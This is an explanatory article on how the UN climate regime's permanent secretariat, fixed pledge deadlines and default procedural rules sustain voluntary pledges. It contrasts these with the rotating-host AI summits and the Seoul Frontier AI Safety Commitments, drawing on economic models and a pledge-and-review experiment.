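# Permanent climate institutions and rotating AI summit hosts: what keeps voluntary pledges alive

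## What is a pledge cycle, and who runs it in climate and in AI?

Under pledge-and-review, each participant sets its own voluntary target, and the group later examines what everyone promised and did. A pledge cycle is the repeated sequence of pledging, reporting, reviewing and pledging again. Governments made pledge-and-review the core of their climate cooperation in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Since 2023, governments have also used a series of international AI summits to seek voluntary promises, mainly from the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

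The yearly United Nations climate conference and the AI summit both change hosts. The climate conference, however, meets under a treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, with a permanent office in Bonn and a five-year schedule for new pledges. The AI summits have no treaty or permanent office, and each host government largely decides what the participants discuss.

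### The four steps

Suppose the tenants of an apartment building want to use less electricity. Each household picks its own target, perhaps 5% or 20%, and nobody can fine a household that misses. They write the targets on a sheet in the hallway and add their meter readings every month. After six months they meet, compare the readings with the targets, and work out whether the building as a whole has saved as much as they had hoped. Then each household sets a new target. The scheme relies on households following each other's example and feeling mildly embarrassed if they miss their targets. It also needs someone to keep the sheet, make sure everyone reads the meter the same way, and call the next meeting.

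Climate diplomacy follows the same order. Article 4 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* requires every country to prepare and submit a climate plan, known as a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Each country chooses what goes in its plan, but it must submit a new one every five years, and each plan should go further than the one before. A public registry holds all the plans.

In the reporting step, each country regularly submits an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and the information needed to track progress towards its NDC. Countries compile the inventories using methods accepted by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science panel. Progress reports are due every two years, and the first deadline was December 2024, according to *10 Years of the Paris Agreement* (2025), a summary by the American climate policy organisation C2ES.

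Technical experts review each country's report and point out where it could improve. The country then discusses its progress with other governments. Article 13 requires this process to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive", and a separate compliance committee works under a similar restriction. Every five years, governments also carry out a global stocktake, which assesses countries' collective progress without grading them individually. They completed the first in 2023.

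The results of the stocktake should inform the next NDCs, which are due two years later. According to C2ES, the first full cycle ended in 2025. The negotiators deliberately chose a weak word in "inform". Each government updates its plan "in a nationally determined manner", so even if the stocktake finds that the collective effort is too small, a government can still conclude that its own share is large enough.

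C2ES's *History of UN Climate Talks* describes the Paris Agreement as a hybrid of binding procedure and nonbinding content. A country is legally required to submit a plan, pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it, and report, but it is not legally required to meet the target in the plan.

### From Japan's proposal to the Paris Agreement

The idea is older than the climate treaty. In June 1991, a year before the Rio Earth Summit, where governments hoped to sign a climate convention, negotiators met in Geneva and spent the first four days on procedure. All Our Yesterdays' *June 23, 1991* (2025), an entry on a climate history website, dates Japan's proposal of pledge-and-review to the day the real talks began. Japan offered it as an alternative to legally binding emission targets, which the United States in particular resisted. According to All Our Yesterdays' *August 2, 1991- Pledge and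 Review…* (2024), the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London later published a report of a workshop held on the proposal that August. Environmental groups were hostile, and the Climate Action Network, a coalition of them, renamed the proposal "hedge and retreat".

Only a weak version of pledge-and-review survived in the UNFCCC. The convention set industrialised countries the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but did not make this target legally binding. That helped governments to adopt the convention, according to *Global Climate Change Governance*, a history by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties set pledge-and-review aside and opened negotiations on binding limits. These led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required developed countries to cut their collective emissions to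 an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012.

Kyoto was a top-down treaty in which governments negotiated a cap and divided it among the developed countries. Its weakness was its limited coverage. Developing countries had no targets, although they produced about half of the world's annual emissions by the early 2000s. President Clinton never submitted the protocol to the US Senate, and President George W. Bush announced that the United States would not ratify it. Several other developed countries declined to take part in a second round of targets.

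Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, but they were far from agreement. *The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change after 20 Years*, an article in the magazine Resources, recounts that President Obama walked uninvited into a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa and offered them a text. Under it, each country would set its own goals for reducing emissions and report on them publicly, which was a return to pledge-and-review. Several developing countries that had not taken part in the negotiations then blocked formal adoption of the text, known as the Copenhagen Accord, so the conference only "took note" of it.

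The accord had no legal force, and IISD points out that it had no mechanism to ensure that the national pledges would add up to enough. But countries responsible for about 80% of global emissions submitted pledges, compared with the roughly 25% covered by Kyoto's first round of targets. A year later, in Cancún, the parties brought the accord's main elements into the UN process as an interim arrangement. They started work on a new agreement for all countries in 2011 and adopted it in Paris on 12 December 2015. By then, the label "pledge-and-review" had dropped out of official use.

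Countries that would not accept a target from outside were willing to write their own, which brought in large emitters that Kyoto had left out. This is the main argument for the method. The main argument against it is that nobody could guarantee that targets countries chose for themselves would be sufficient. Defenders of the Paris design answer that a stricter treaty was never on offer and that repeated rounds of pledges can make up for a modest start, but this depends on the later rounds taking place.

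### Who does what at a climate conference

The UNFCCC has 198 parties, according to its *About the secretariat*. Nearly all are countries, and the European Union is also a party. Their decision-making body, the Conference of the Parties (COP), meets every year unless the parties decide otherwise. The meetings are also called COPs, and the 2015 Paris conference, the twenty-first, is COP 21.

The government that chairs a COP holds its presidency, which rotates among five UN regional groups: Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and a group made up of Western Europe and others. The president tries to bring delegations to consensus and may not represent a party at the same time. The presiding country is usually also the host, which supplies the buildings, translation services and much of the security. The UNFCCC's *How COPs are organized* gives two exceptions.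 Fiji presided over COP 23 while the delegates met in Bonn for logistical reasons, and Chile kept the presidency of COP 25 after the conference had to move to Madrid at short notice. If no country offers to host, the meeting takes place in Bonn.

The secretariat, the permanent staff that serves the climate treaty, is based in Bonn. Governments created it through Article 8 of the convention. According to the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, the secretariat arranges the sessions and compiles and passes on the reports that countries submit, and the first COP had to designate a permanent one. About 15 people did this work when the negotiations began in 1991, and the staff now numbers around 450. They organise the yearly COP and the smaller sessions between COPs, help review national reports, and maintain the NDC registry.

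The secretariat has no authority over what a country pledges. The UNFCCC calls it the "impartial administrator" of the process, and much of its work is getting delegates into the right room with the right documents. A presidency that performs badly can spoil a conference, but the secretariat still keeps the registry and the reports and prepares the next session, under rules that no single host can rewrite.

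### The AI summits and the Seoul commitments

The first four AI summits took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates of the fifth, in Geneva, as 21 and 22 June 2027, and Swissinfo names the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028.

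At Seoul, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Each company promised to publish, before the Paris summit, a safety framework that explains how it will measure severe risks from its models and what it will do if a model reaches certain thresholds.

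Four more companies (Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai) had joined by February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the AI evaluation organisation METR.

No office like the one in Bonn looks after these promises. The British government, which hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second, keeps the official list of signatories on its website. It added the new names on 7 February 2025, days before France opened the third summit, according to the update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

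Shortly before the Paris meeting, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) observed in a policy memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, that the series relied heavily on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly and secure commitments. They also counted the lack of a formal framework among its early strengths, since governments had managed to meet regularly without one. A willing and expert host can move fast without a framework, but they warned that later hosts may lack the same expertise in the safety of advanced AI.

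### Limits of the comparison

Countries make the climate pledges, while companies made the pledges at Seoul that came with a deadline. Governments signed separate texts there, ten countries and the European Union on the first day and 27 countries and the European Union on the second, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A government that promises to cut emissions must change the behaviour of power stations, farmers and drivers, whereas an AI company can decide to hold back its own model. But a company has competitors and trade secrets, and the companies' Seoul commitments allow it to keep information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

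The pledges also differ in legal force. A country that wants to leave the Paris Agreement must give written notice, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later at the earliest. The Seoul commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, have no exit procedure because they are not legally binding. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided that they explain the change publicly. The text also covers only part of the pledge cycle. It contains pledges, a duty to publish and a deadline at the Paris summit, but it does not assign an outside body to review the frameworks or set a date for a new round.

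Measurement may be the hardest difference to remove. Countries count emissions in tonnes, using agreed methods. Their NDCs take various forms, such as an absolute cut or a cut relative to economic output, but analysts can convert them into tonnes and add them up, which a global stocktake of emissions requires. AI risk has no such unit. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds and may base them on model capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. If one company sets its threshold at a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and another at a certain estimated probability of mass casualties, a reviewer can't add the two together. The reviewer can still check whether each company kept the commitments in its own framework, or compare the frameworks for shared elements, as METR has done.

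## Why might a permanent office help voluntary promises last?

Keeping a voluntary promise requires a sacrifice now, while breaking it has consequences only if somebody later finds out and treats the pledger worse for it. A permanent office could make discovery more likely, because it has its own mandate, staff and budget and remains responsible for the pledges whoever hosts the next meeting. Whether that is enough depends on how much the pledger gains by breaking the promise and how much it stands to lose.

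### When keeping a pledge pays

Suppose an AI company promises at a summit to run safety tests before releasing new models. The tests cost €10 million per summit round, and the company decides each time whether to run them. If it skips them and someone checks at the next summit, customers, governments and other pledgers trust it less, and that loss of trust costs it €10 million at each of the next four rounds, or €40 million. If nobody checks, the company saves €10 million and keeps its reputation. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any pledge of this kind.

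| Chance of a later check | Expected loss from breaking the pledge | Net gain from breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €40 million | −€30 million |
| 50% | €20 million | −€10 million |
| 25% | €10 million | 0 |
| 10% | €4 million | €6 million |
| 0% | 0 | €10 million |

Keeping the pledge stops paying when the chance of a check falls below 25%. That threshold depends on how many more rounds the company expects. If it expects only two, it has €20 million of reputation at stake, and the threshold rises to 50%. If it expects only one, it breaks even by keeping the pledge only when a check is certain. Delay also raises the threshold. If the whole €40 million loss falls five years from now, and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, the loss is worth about €25 million today and the threshold is 40%.

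Checking has no effect on a pledger with little reputation to lose. If being caught would cost the company only €8 million in total, it gains by skipping the tests, no matter how closely anyone watches.

### The five jobs behind a check

A check requires someone to call a meeting, produce the original promise, get a report from the pledger, use it to determine whether the pledger kept its promise, and find time on the agenda to discuss it. If each step has an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, all five succeed 33% of the time. That is enough to make the company in the example keep its pledge. But if a new host has other interests and the chance of getting on the agenda drops to 50%, the overall chance falls to 20%, and the company gains by dropping its pledge.

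A review date fixed in advance affects how pledgers act before the review. A company deciding in March whether to pay for tests will take a review scheduled for November more seriously than one that a government may or may not organise. A fixed date also makes it harder for the company to say, year after year, that the work is still under way.

Records matter most when a company wants to drop a promise quietly. If the only copy is on the company's own website, it can soften the wording, and later readers will find that its conduct matches the revised promise. Once someone else holds a dated copy, the company has to keep the promise, retract it openly or risk having the two versions compared.

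The easiest way to break a promise is often to stay silent, because a missing report might mean failure, a staff shortage or forgetfulness. Officials who send reminders and publish a list of late reports remove much of that ambiguity. They can also make it easier for pledgers who always meant to comply, for example by supplying a template.

A permanent office might also make pledges easier to compare. A government can promise a 30% cut measured against a forecast it wrote itself, and meet the target without doing much. Common units and baselines make it harder to get credit for that. They also let each pledger see whether the others are doing their share, which matters to those who will act only if others do.

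Even a well-documented failure to keep a pledge has few consequences if the next meeting is about something else. Hosts want a successful event and have little reason to embarrass their guests, so an old pledge can drop off the agenda without anyone deciding to abandon it. If officials at a permanent office routinely put the pledge on the agenda, anyone who wants to avoid the subject has to ask for its removal.

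Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, explained more generally what governments get from such bodies. They identified centralisation (one body does the collective work) and independence (it has some freedom from its members) as the two key properties. Keeping a calendar and an archive mainly takes centralisation. Chasing a powerful government for a late report, or pointing out that its pledge is easier than its neighbour's, also takes some independence. A rotating host can centralise the work for a year, but it usually has its own pledges to defend, or those of its companies.

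Outsiders can do part of a permanent office's work. METR compares AI companies' safety frameworks without a mandate from any summit, and journalists can keep records of old promises. But they can't put an item on an official agenda, and they may stop when their funding or interest runs out.

### Does review change what people do?

This assumes that pledgers care about a review that carries no penalty, which in theory they shouldn't. In slides prepared before the Paris conference, Barrett (2015) called the review process "cheap talk" in theory, but added that earlier experiments had found people sensitive to social feedback. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) then tested the process on 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, in 39 groups of five.

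Each player received five black poker chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red ones worth €1 each, and chose how many to contribute to the group. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each of the five players. Contributions also reduced the risk of a "catastrophe" that would cost every player €20. The catastrophe was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, and its probability then fell steadily to zero at 100 chips. A player who added a red chip beyond the fiftieth therefore gave up €1 and got back about €0.45, made up of the €0.05 payment and €0.40 from lowering the risk of losing €20 by two percentage points. The group got back €2.25. Each player went home with €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed, but each individual did better by holding back. The instructions did not mention climate change.

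Players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged a number of chips and contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Ten groups played only this basic game. In the others, players also graded each other on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Everyone saw the average grades, which did not affect payouts. Ten groups graded after the pledges, nine between the two contribution stages, and ten after the last contribution.

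Review raised targets and pledges more clearly than it raised contributions. Groups that graded after the pledges or at the end set significantly higher targets than groups without review. Pledges were higher under all three timings, though some of those differences were only weakly significant. Grading after the pledges or at the midpoint did not significantly change contributions. When groups graded at the end, average contributions were 19% higher than without review, and the average probability of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%. That result was borderline, because a difference at least this large would turn up about 11% of the time if review had no effect.

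Barrett and Dannenberg traced how the effect worked. Review led players to propose higher targets, by about 13 chips out of 100 under the two more effective timings. Higher targets went with higher pledges, which made players expect more from each other. Players who expected more contributed more. After accounting for these links, the researchers found no direct effect of review on contributions.

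The players judged each other by what they could see. Right after the pledges, they gave good grades for generous pledges. At the midpoint they graded only the chips already contributed, and at the end they marked down players who had pledged much and given less. One or two free riders (players who contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage) almost guaranteed a bad result, partly because the others then cut their own contributions. Only 11 of the 39 groups contributed at least 75 chips.

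The groups without review also saw every target, pledge and contribution, in the same units and on a schedule they knew in advance. This is the most important detail for the case for a permanent office, because the experimenters had in effect done most of an office's work for all 39 groups. The experiment therefore measured what peer judgement adds to a complete record, not what happens when the record is missing or the next meeting never takes place. There was also no later round in which a bad grade could have consequences for a player, so the effect of review might be larger among governments or companies that meet again. Barrett and Dannenberg gave reasons to expect a smaller effect, including that free riding generally gets worse as groups grow. They recommended keeping pledge-and-review but combining it with other measures, such as agreements on individual gases.

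### What parties pledge in the first place

Even if an office gets every party to keep its pledge, it achieves little if the pledges are small. *A Theory of Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2022) models how the size of pledges is determined. Each party proposes only its own contribution, and then all the parties must approve the whole set. If one refuses, everyone has to wait for a new attempt.

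In Harstad's model, no party knows exactly how long the others will tolerate delay, so none can work out the smallest pledge they would accept. A small pledge might lead someone to reject the package, which gives each party a reason to offer more. The main result is that each pledge maximises a weighted product of all the parties' gains from the agreement, which economists call an asymmetric Nash product. With two countries whose gains are *A* and *B*, the first country chooses its pledge to maximise *A* × *B*^*w*, where *w* is the weight it puts on the other's gain.

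Suppose two countries are identical. Each unit of emissions that either one cuts is worth 10 to each of them, and cutting *x* units costs a country *x*²/2. The formula then gives a pledge of 10 × (1 + *w*), where *w* is the weight each country gives to the other's gain. If *w* is zero, each country pledges 10 units, as it would out of self-interest, and gains 150. If *w* is one half, each pledges 15 units and gains 187.5. They reach the best joint result, with each pledging 20 units and gaining 200, only if each gives the other's gain the same weight as its own.

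Harstad found that the weight a pledge gives to others' interests grows with the uncertainty about their patience. It shrinks when the parties' shocks are correlated, presumably because a partner is then most likely to refuse when delay doesn't hurt the pledger much either. Because the weights differ from one pledge to the next, some other set of pledges would generally leave everyone better off.

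This model has no secretariat, and ambition in it comes from the power to refuse. Governments used that power when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, but they do not vote on each other's later NDCs. In later rounds, review therefore has to supply the pressure that the risk of rejection creates in the model.

A treaty with modest pledges may still attract more countries. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2023) uses a larger model in which the bargaining method also affects participation and investment in technology, and its predictions are consistent with the move from Kyoto to Paris. In the model in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements* (Eichner and Schopf, 2021), the Paris method also produces a large coalition and the Kyoto method a small one, but the Kyoto method leaves countries better off in a large set of economies.

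### Why governments often choose to have no office

Governments often prefer to work without a permanent office, even though they could create one to help keep their promises. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011) examines groups of states, such as the G20, that meet regularly and share a purpose but have no treaty or independent secretariat. It lists four attractions of this arrangement: governments give up less autonomy, can change course more easily, keep more control over information, and spend less time and effort on negotiation. In August 2011, for example, G20 governments discussed falling financial markets in an unannounced conference call and published neither an agenda nor minutes.

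The same features make such groups poor at monitoring. Vabulas and Snidal argued that an informal group can pool information and settle on common standards, but works poorly when members have reason to cheat and others need to catch them. This is a problem for pledge-and-review, because the informal settings that may be best for obtaining promises may also be poorly suited to checking them.

Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argued that informal bodies are attractive because they let independent bureaucrats in powerful states keep control of their international activities and help politicians get around domestic opponents of their foreign policies. If Roger is right, having no office may suit the governments involved even where an office would make the promises more reliable.

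But informal groups are not especially short-lived. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, assembled data on 149 of them, starting with the Concert of Europe in 1815. By 2017, only 19 (13%) had ended without a replacement, compared with 178 of 528 formal organisations (34%). Vabulas and Snidal urged caution because the informal groups are generally younger and have had less time to end. The informal total also includes 36 groups that later became more formal. Excluding them raises the share that ended to about 17%, still half the formal rate.

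Those 36 groups suggest that some governments eventually saw the need for more structure. Thirty-two of them acquired a permanent secretariat, and 11 of those also acquired a treaty. Groups that acquired both took more than 20 years on average to do so. Another 94 continued without either, and their average age was 19 years.

These figures count groups that continued to meet. They do not show whether members kept their promises, and a group may survive because it moves on to new subjects. France, Germany and Poland founded the Weimar Triangle in 1991 to support political reconciliation. Ten years later it was helping Poland to join the European Union, and in 2018 Chancellor Angela Merkel tried to revive it to deal with energy, Russia and refugees. Changing subjects keeps a forum useful to its members, but they can easily forget a promise made at an early meeting as the agenda changes.

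Some arrangements fall in between. E-International Relations' *Low-Cost Institutions* argues that informal bodies and public-private partnerships offer many of the benefits of treaty-based institutions, including better information and more stable expectations, though sometimes in weaker form. An informal group can also borrow staff from an existing organisation. According to Vabulas and Snidal, governments ran GATT, the world trade agreement, this way for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

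### Diverging interests and the "straitjacket"

Sceptics doubt that the office makes much difference in any of these forms. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in the 1990s that international institutions mostly reflect the interests of powerful states and have little influence of their own. On this view, governments keep the promises that suit them, with or without an office, and an office that pressed them to do more would lose its money or its mandate. *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, a reply to Mearsheimer, objected to the claim that American policymakers favoured institutions out of hostility to realism, the school of thought that puts state power first. It called this an assertion of "collective delusion" and argued that it was hard to reconcile with realism's dominant role.

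Vabulas and Snidal found that 32% of informal groups deal mainly with security, compared with 4% of formal organisations. They took this as evidence that governments do use international bodies for the matters they care about most. It equally shows that, on those matters, governments often avoid creating an office that could act on its own.

Other critics object to pledge-and-review itself. Harstad's slides for *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* include a 2016 warning from Robert Keohane and Michael Oppenheimer that many governments would be tempted to use the Paris Agreement's vagueness to limit what they proposed. A year earlier, the economists Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole had called the strategy "completely inadequate". A better archive would not resolve either objection. In the example above, these are cases where keeping the promise costs more than the pledger's reputation is worth,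 or where the pledger promised only what it had already planned.

The climate secretariat shows how constrained a permanent office can be. Busch (2009), in *The climate secretariat*, described it as "making a living in a straitjacket". Governments had given it a narrow mandate, and Busch attributed its limited influence to the nature of the climate problem, where the stakes are high and interests diverge. Small size alone does not explain the secretariat's weakness. *Reflections on the Role of International Public Administrations in the Anthropocene*, a retrospective on the research project Busch contributed to, recalls that the "tiny" secretariat of the ozone treaties played a powerful role.

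Later researchers found the climate secretariat less constrained. Hickmann, Widerberg and colleagues, in *The Evolution of International Environmental Bureaucracies*, found that it had gradually expanded its activities by raising awareness, building norms and mobilising others to act. Saerbeck, Well and colleagues (2020), in *Brokering climate action*, also studied its role between governments and other groups with a stake in climate policy. The secretariat gained this influence by working around governments, and it gives the staff no new power to make a country keep its NDC.

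Even a permanent office under tight political limits may be useful for voluntary pledges. Its staff need little political freedom to announce a date, store a document or place an item on a draft agenda. They need more to chase an important government for a late report or to compare its pledge with those of its rivals, and governments have the most reason to restrict those tasks.

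## What keeps the climate cycle moving between conferences?

Years ago, governments adopted treaties and standing rules that set when new climate pledges are due and bring unfinished subjects up again. These apply every year unless the parties agree to depart from them, so officials in Bonn rarely need to persuade anyone that a pledge is due or a subject should be reopened.

The rules serve three treaties: the UNFCCC, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. *Pocket Guide to UNFCCC Architecture and Processes* (Ogolla and Fry, 2020) explains that each has its own members and governing body. The three bodies meet at the same time and place and share a secretariat, so most people call the whole event a COP. Only countries that belong to the Paris Agreement can take decisions under it.

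### When pledges are due

The Paris Agreement requires a new NDC every five years but does not specify the year or month. Governments set those in the decision adopting the agreement, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016). Some countries had already drawn up plans ending in 2025, and others had drawn up plans ending in 2030. Both groups were to submit new or updated plans by 2020 and every five years after that, which put them on the same schedule.

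NDCs must also reach the secretariat at least nine to twelve months before the relevant conference. COP 30 opened in Belém, Brazil, on 10 November 2025, so the deadline was 10 February 2025. The interval gives the secretariat time to write a synthesis report, which adds up the plans and estimates what emissions would be if every country kept its promises.

Someone has to add up the national climate plans, because no government can see the combined shortfall from its own plan alone. The synthesis prepared for the 2015 Paris conference projected emissions of 55 billion tonnes in 2030 under the plans submitted by then, and governments noted that staying below 2°C of warming would mean reducing emissions to 40 billion. The synthesis did not specify how much of the 15-billion-tonne gap each country should close.

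A synthesis can cover only the plans that have arrived. According to IISD, the 2025 report took in 64 new NDCs, representing about 30% of global emissions, because many governments were late. The secretariat's annual report for that year, from the UNFCCC (2026), gives a higher count of 86 NDCs from 113 parties. (The European Union and its 27 members share one plan.)

Each NDC must go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but no official body tests whether it does. The compliance committee checks that each country has submitted an NDC but does not judge its content. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) records that members could not agree on what makes an NDC a successor to the previous one. Some thought it must run to a later year, while others would accept a different kind of improvement.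 The committee named only a minimum test of whether the stocktake had informed an NDC, which was that the government had submitted it after 13 December 2023, when the first stocktake ended. It also reminded late governments that it had no power to move their deadline.

The next two-yearly progress reports are due at the end of 2026, but the least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion.

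### What the stocktake adds

In the global stocktake under Article 14 of the Paris Agreement, governments assess emissions, how well countries are adapting to a warmer climate, and how much money and technology poorer countries receive. The secretariat's mission framework (UNFCCC, 2025) lists the evidence for the second stocktake, including the synthesis reports on NDCs and on progress reports, and the assessments of the UN's climate science panel.

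The stocktake ends with a text that governments negotiate at a COP. Governments meeting in Dubai in December 2023 called for a transition away from fossil fuels and a tripling of renewable energy capacity by 2030.

They also arranged further talks on the results. C2ES's *Negotiations on the Global Stocktake* (2025) describes a yearly dialogue on how countries are using the results to prepare their NDCs, another on implementing them, and work on improving the next stocktake. The implementation dialogue runs until 2028, according to the stocktake decision published by the UNFCCC.

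The secretariat found that 88% of the NDCs submitted by the end of September 2025 mentioned the stocktake as an influence, and 80% explained how it had shaped parts of the plan. These are governments' own accounts, and a government can cite the stocktake but still set the target it would have chosen without it.

### One country's plan from 2023 to 2030

The United Kingdom's NDC can serve as an example of who acts at each step.

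| When | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | The first stocktake ends at COP 28 in Dubai | All parties to the Paris Agreement, including the UK |
| By 31 December 2024 | First progress report | The British government writes it and outside experts review it |
| By 10 February 2025 | NDC for 2035 | The British government submits it and the secretariat registers it |
| Before COP 30 in November 2025 | Synthesis report | The secretariat |
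| By 31 December 2026 | Second progress report | The British government, then the reviewers |
| Late 2028 | The second stocktake ends at COP 33 | All parties |
| By about February 2030 | Next NDC | The British government |
| Before COP 35 in late 2030 | Synthesis report | The secretariat |

When the Dubai conference ended, the UK had promised to cut its emissions by at least 68% from 1990 levels by 2030. In October 2024 the Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser, recommended a cut of 81% by 2035. Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that target at COP 29 in Baku the following month. The government submitted it on 30 January 2025, eleven days before the deadline, and did not need approval from any foreign government or UN official.

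The secretariat's role was to record each country's pledge, or nationally determined contribution (NDC), in an online registry. When a country submitted a new NDC, the registry could file the old one as archived even if its target still had years to run. A reader looking up Britain's 2030 target might have concluded that it had lapsed. The compliance committee raised the issue in April 2025, and by July the secretariat had changed the registry so that a country could have two active NDCs.

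The 2028 stocktake will not include an assessment of Britain's 81% target. The third round of progress reports is due only at the end of that year, so negotiators will have to rely mainly on the first two. British ministers will then choose the next target, probably for 2040. They must explain how the stocktake informed their choice and set the target above 81%, but they will again decide how far above.

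### Rules that apply by default

The dates above would mean little if a COP could fail to meet or leave the subject off its agenda. The draft rules of procedure, reproduced in the UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996), make both difficult. They repeat the yearly session requirement in Article 7 of the convention, as published by the UNFCCC, and add that each session sets the date of the next. The default venue is the seat of the secretariat, now Bonn.

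The secretariat drafts the provisional agenda "in agreement with the President" and must send it out at least six weeks before the opening. The rules list what belongs on the agenda, including items that arise from the convention, items that an earlier session scheduled, the budget, and anything a party proposes in time. A president therefore cannot simply omit an unwelcome subject. Delegates may delete or postpone an item when they adopt the agenda, but only the COP as a whole can make that decision.

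Under Rule 16, an agenda item that delegates have not finished "shall be included automatically in the agenda of the next ordinary session", unless the COP decides otherwise.

Rule 16 protects agenda items but does not directly cover individual pledges, so it does not put a country's missed target on the next agenda. Reviewers may notice the failure in the country's progress report, which is why the reporting duties matter as much as the calendar.

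### Consensus without a voting rule

Governments have never formally adopted these rules. Since COP 1 in 1995, they have applied the draft, except for Rule 42 on voting. The draft of Rule 42 contains two alternatives. One would allow a two-thirds majority to decide matters of substance as a last resort. The other would require consensus on everything except financial matters, which would need a two-thirds majority. The convention requires consensus to adopt the rules, so a country that wants to keep its power to block decisions can prevent the adoption of majority voting.

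In practice, the COP decides by consensus, which in UN usage means that no party formally objects. In the C2ES discussion paper *Achieving a More Effective UNFCCC Process*, Guilanpour (2025) called this requirement the biggest technical obstacle to a more efficient process. He saw little prospect of a move to voting and noted that talks on even modest reforms had gone on for years.

The consensus requirement also protects the schedule. Article 14 allows the parties to cancel the 2028 stocktake, but if a large emitter proposed this, a single small island state could object and the stocktake would go ahead. Consensus makes removing an agreed date as hard as adding a stronger obligation, which helps explain how a process that often fails to reach new agreements can keep its calendar.

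The weak point is the opening of each session, when delegates have to adopt the agenda. In Doha in 2012, the Qatari president of COP 18 declared a package of decisions adopted although Russia objected. The following June, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine demanded a new agenda item on how the process takes decisions. Because of the dispute, one of the two standing committees in Bonn could not adopt its agenda and lost the entire session.

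Decision-making became an item on the COP's agenda later in 2013. Thirteen years later, delegates at COP 31 in Antalya, Turkey, again failed to finish the item and passed it to the next conference under Rule 16, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), published by the advocacy group Third World Network. Rule 16 can keep a dispute on the agenda for years without bringing it closer to a settlement.

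### The secretariat's work and money

Under the rules of procedure, the secretariat arranges interpretation, translates and distributes documents, makes sound recordings, and keeps the records of each session. It published about 340 official documents for the 2025 meetings. Article 8 of the convention also requires it to help developing countries, on request, compile the information they must report.

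Other tasks need more judgement. The secretariat negotiates an agreement with each host country, covering matters such as participants' legal immunities. It also gives legal briefings to incoming presidencies and has written a guide for people who chair meetings. Its mission framework describes this "institutional memory" as a way to maintain continuity while hosts rotate. This is the secretariat's own account of its value, but a government presiding for the first time does have perhaps a year or two to learn procedures that some delegates have used for decades.

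The staff also support the compliance committee, which sent 256 notifications to governments in 2025, many of them about late NDCs. The committee decides whether to open a case, but it works from the secretariat's lists of what governments have and have not submitted.

At the 2025 mid-year talks in Bonn, governments agreed on a core budget of €81.5 million for the UN climate secretariat for 2026–2027. The core budget funded 181 staff in 2025 (Abnett, 2025, *Countries agree 10% increase for UN climate budget*). The United States has the largest assigned share, at 22%, and China's share rose from 15% to 20%. Bloomberg Philanthropies, a private foundation, promised to cover the American contribution. Late payments by large donors had already forced the secretariat to cancel some events.

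The core budget paid for about a third of the €227.2 million the secretariat spent in 2024–2025, according to the UNFCCC's *Budget performance for the biennium 2024–2025 as at 31 December 2025* (2026). The largest amount, €94.8 million, came from a fund for supplementary activities. Governments jointly approve the core budget, while the head of the secretariat approves the budgets of supplementary projects. The supplementary money lets the secretariat do much more than governments have jointly agreed to fund, but it is less predictable than the core budget.

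### Bonn in June, and the bureau

The process has two standing committees, known as subsidiary bodies. One advises on science and technology and the other on implementation. They meet alongside the COP and again in Bonn in the middle of the year, most recently from 8 to 18 June 2026. Delegates use the Bonn session to narrow draft texts before ministers see them. Governments can also question each other there about their progress reports, and three countries completed that discussion in June 2025.

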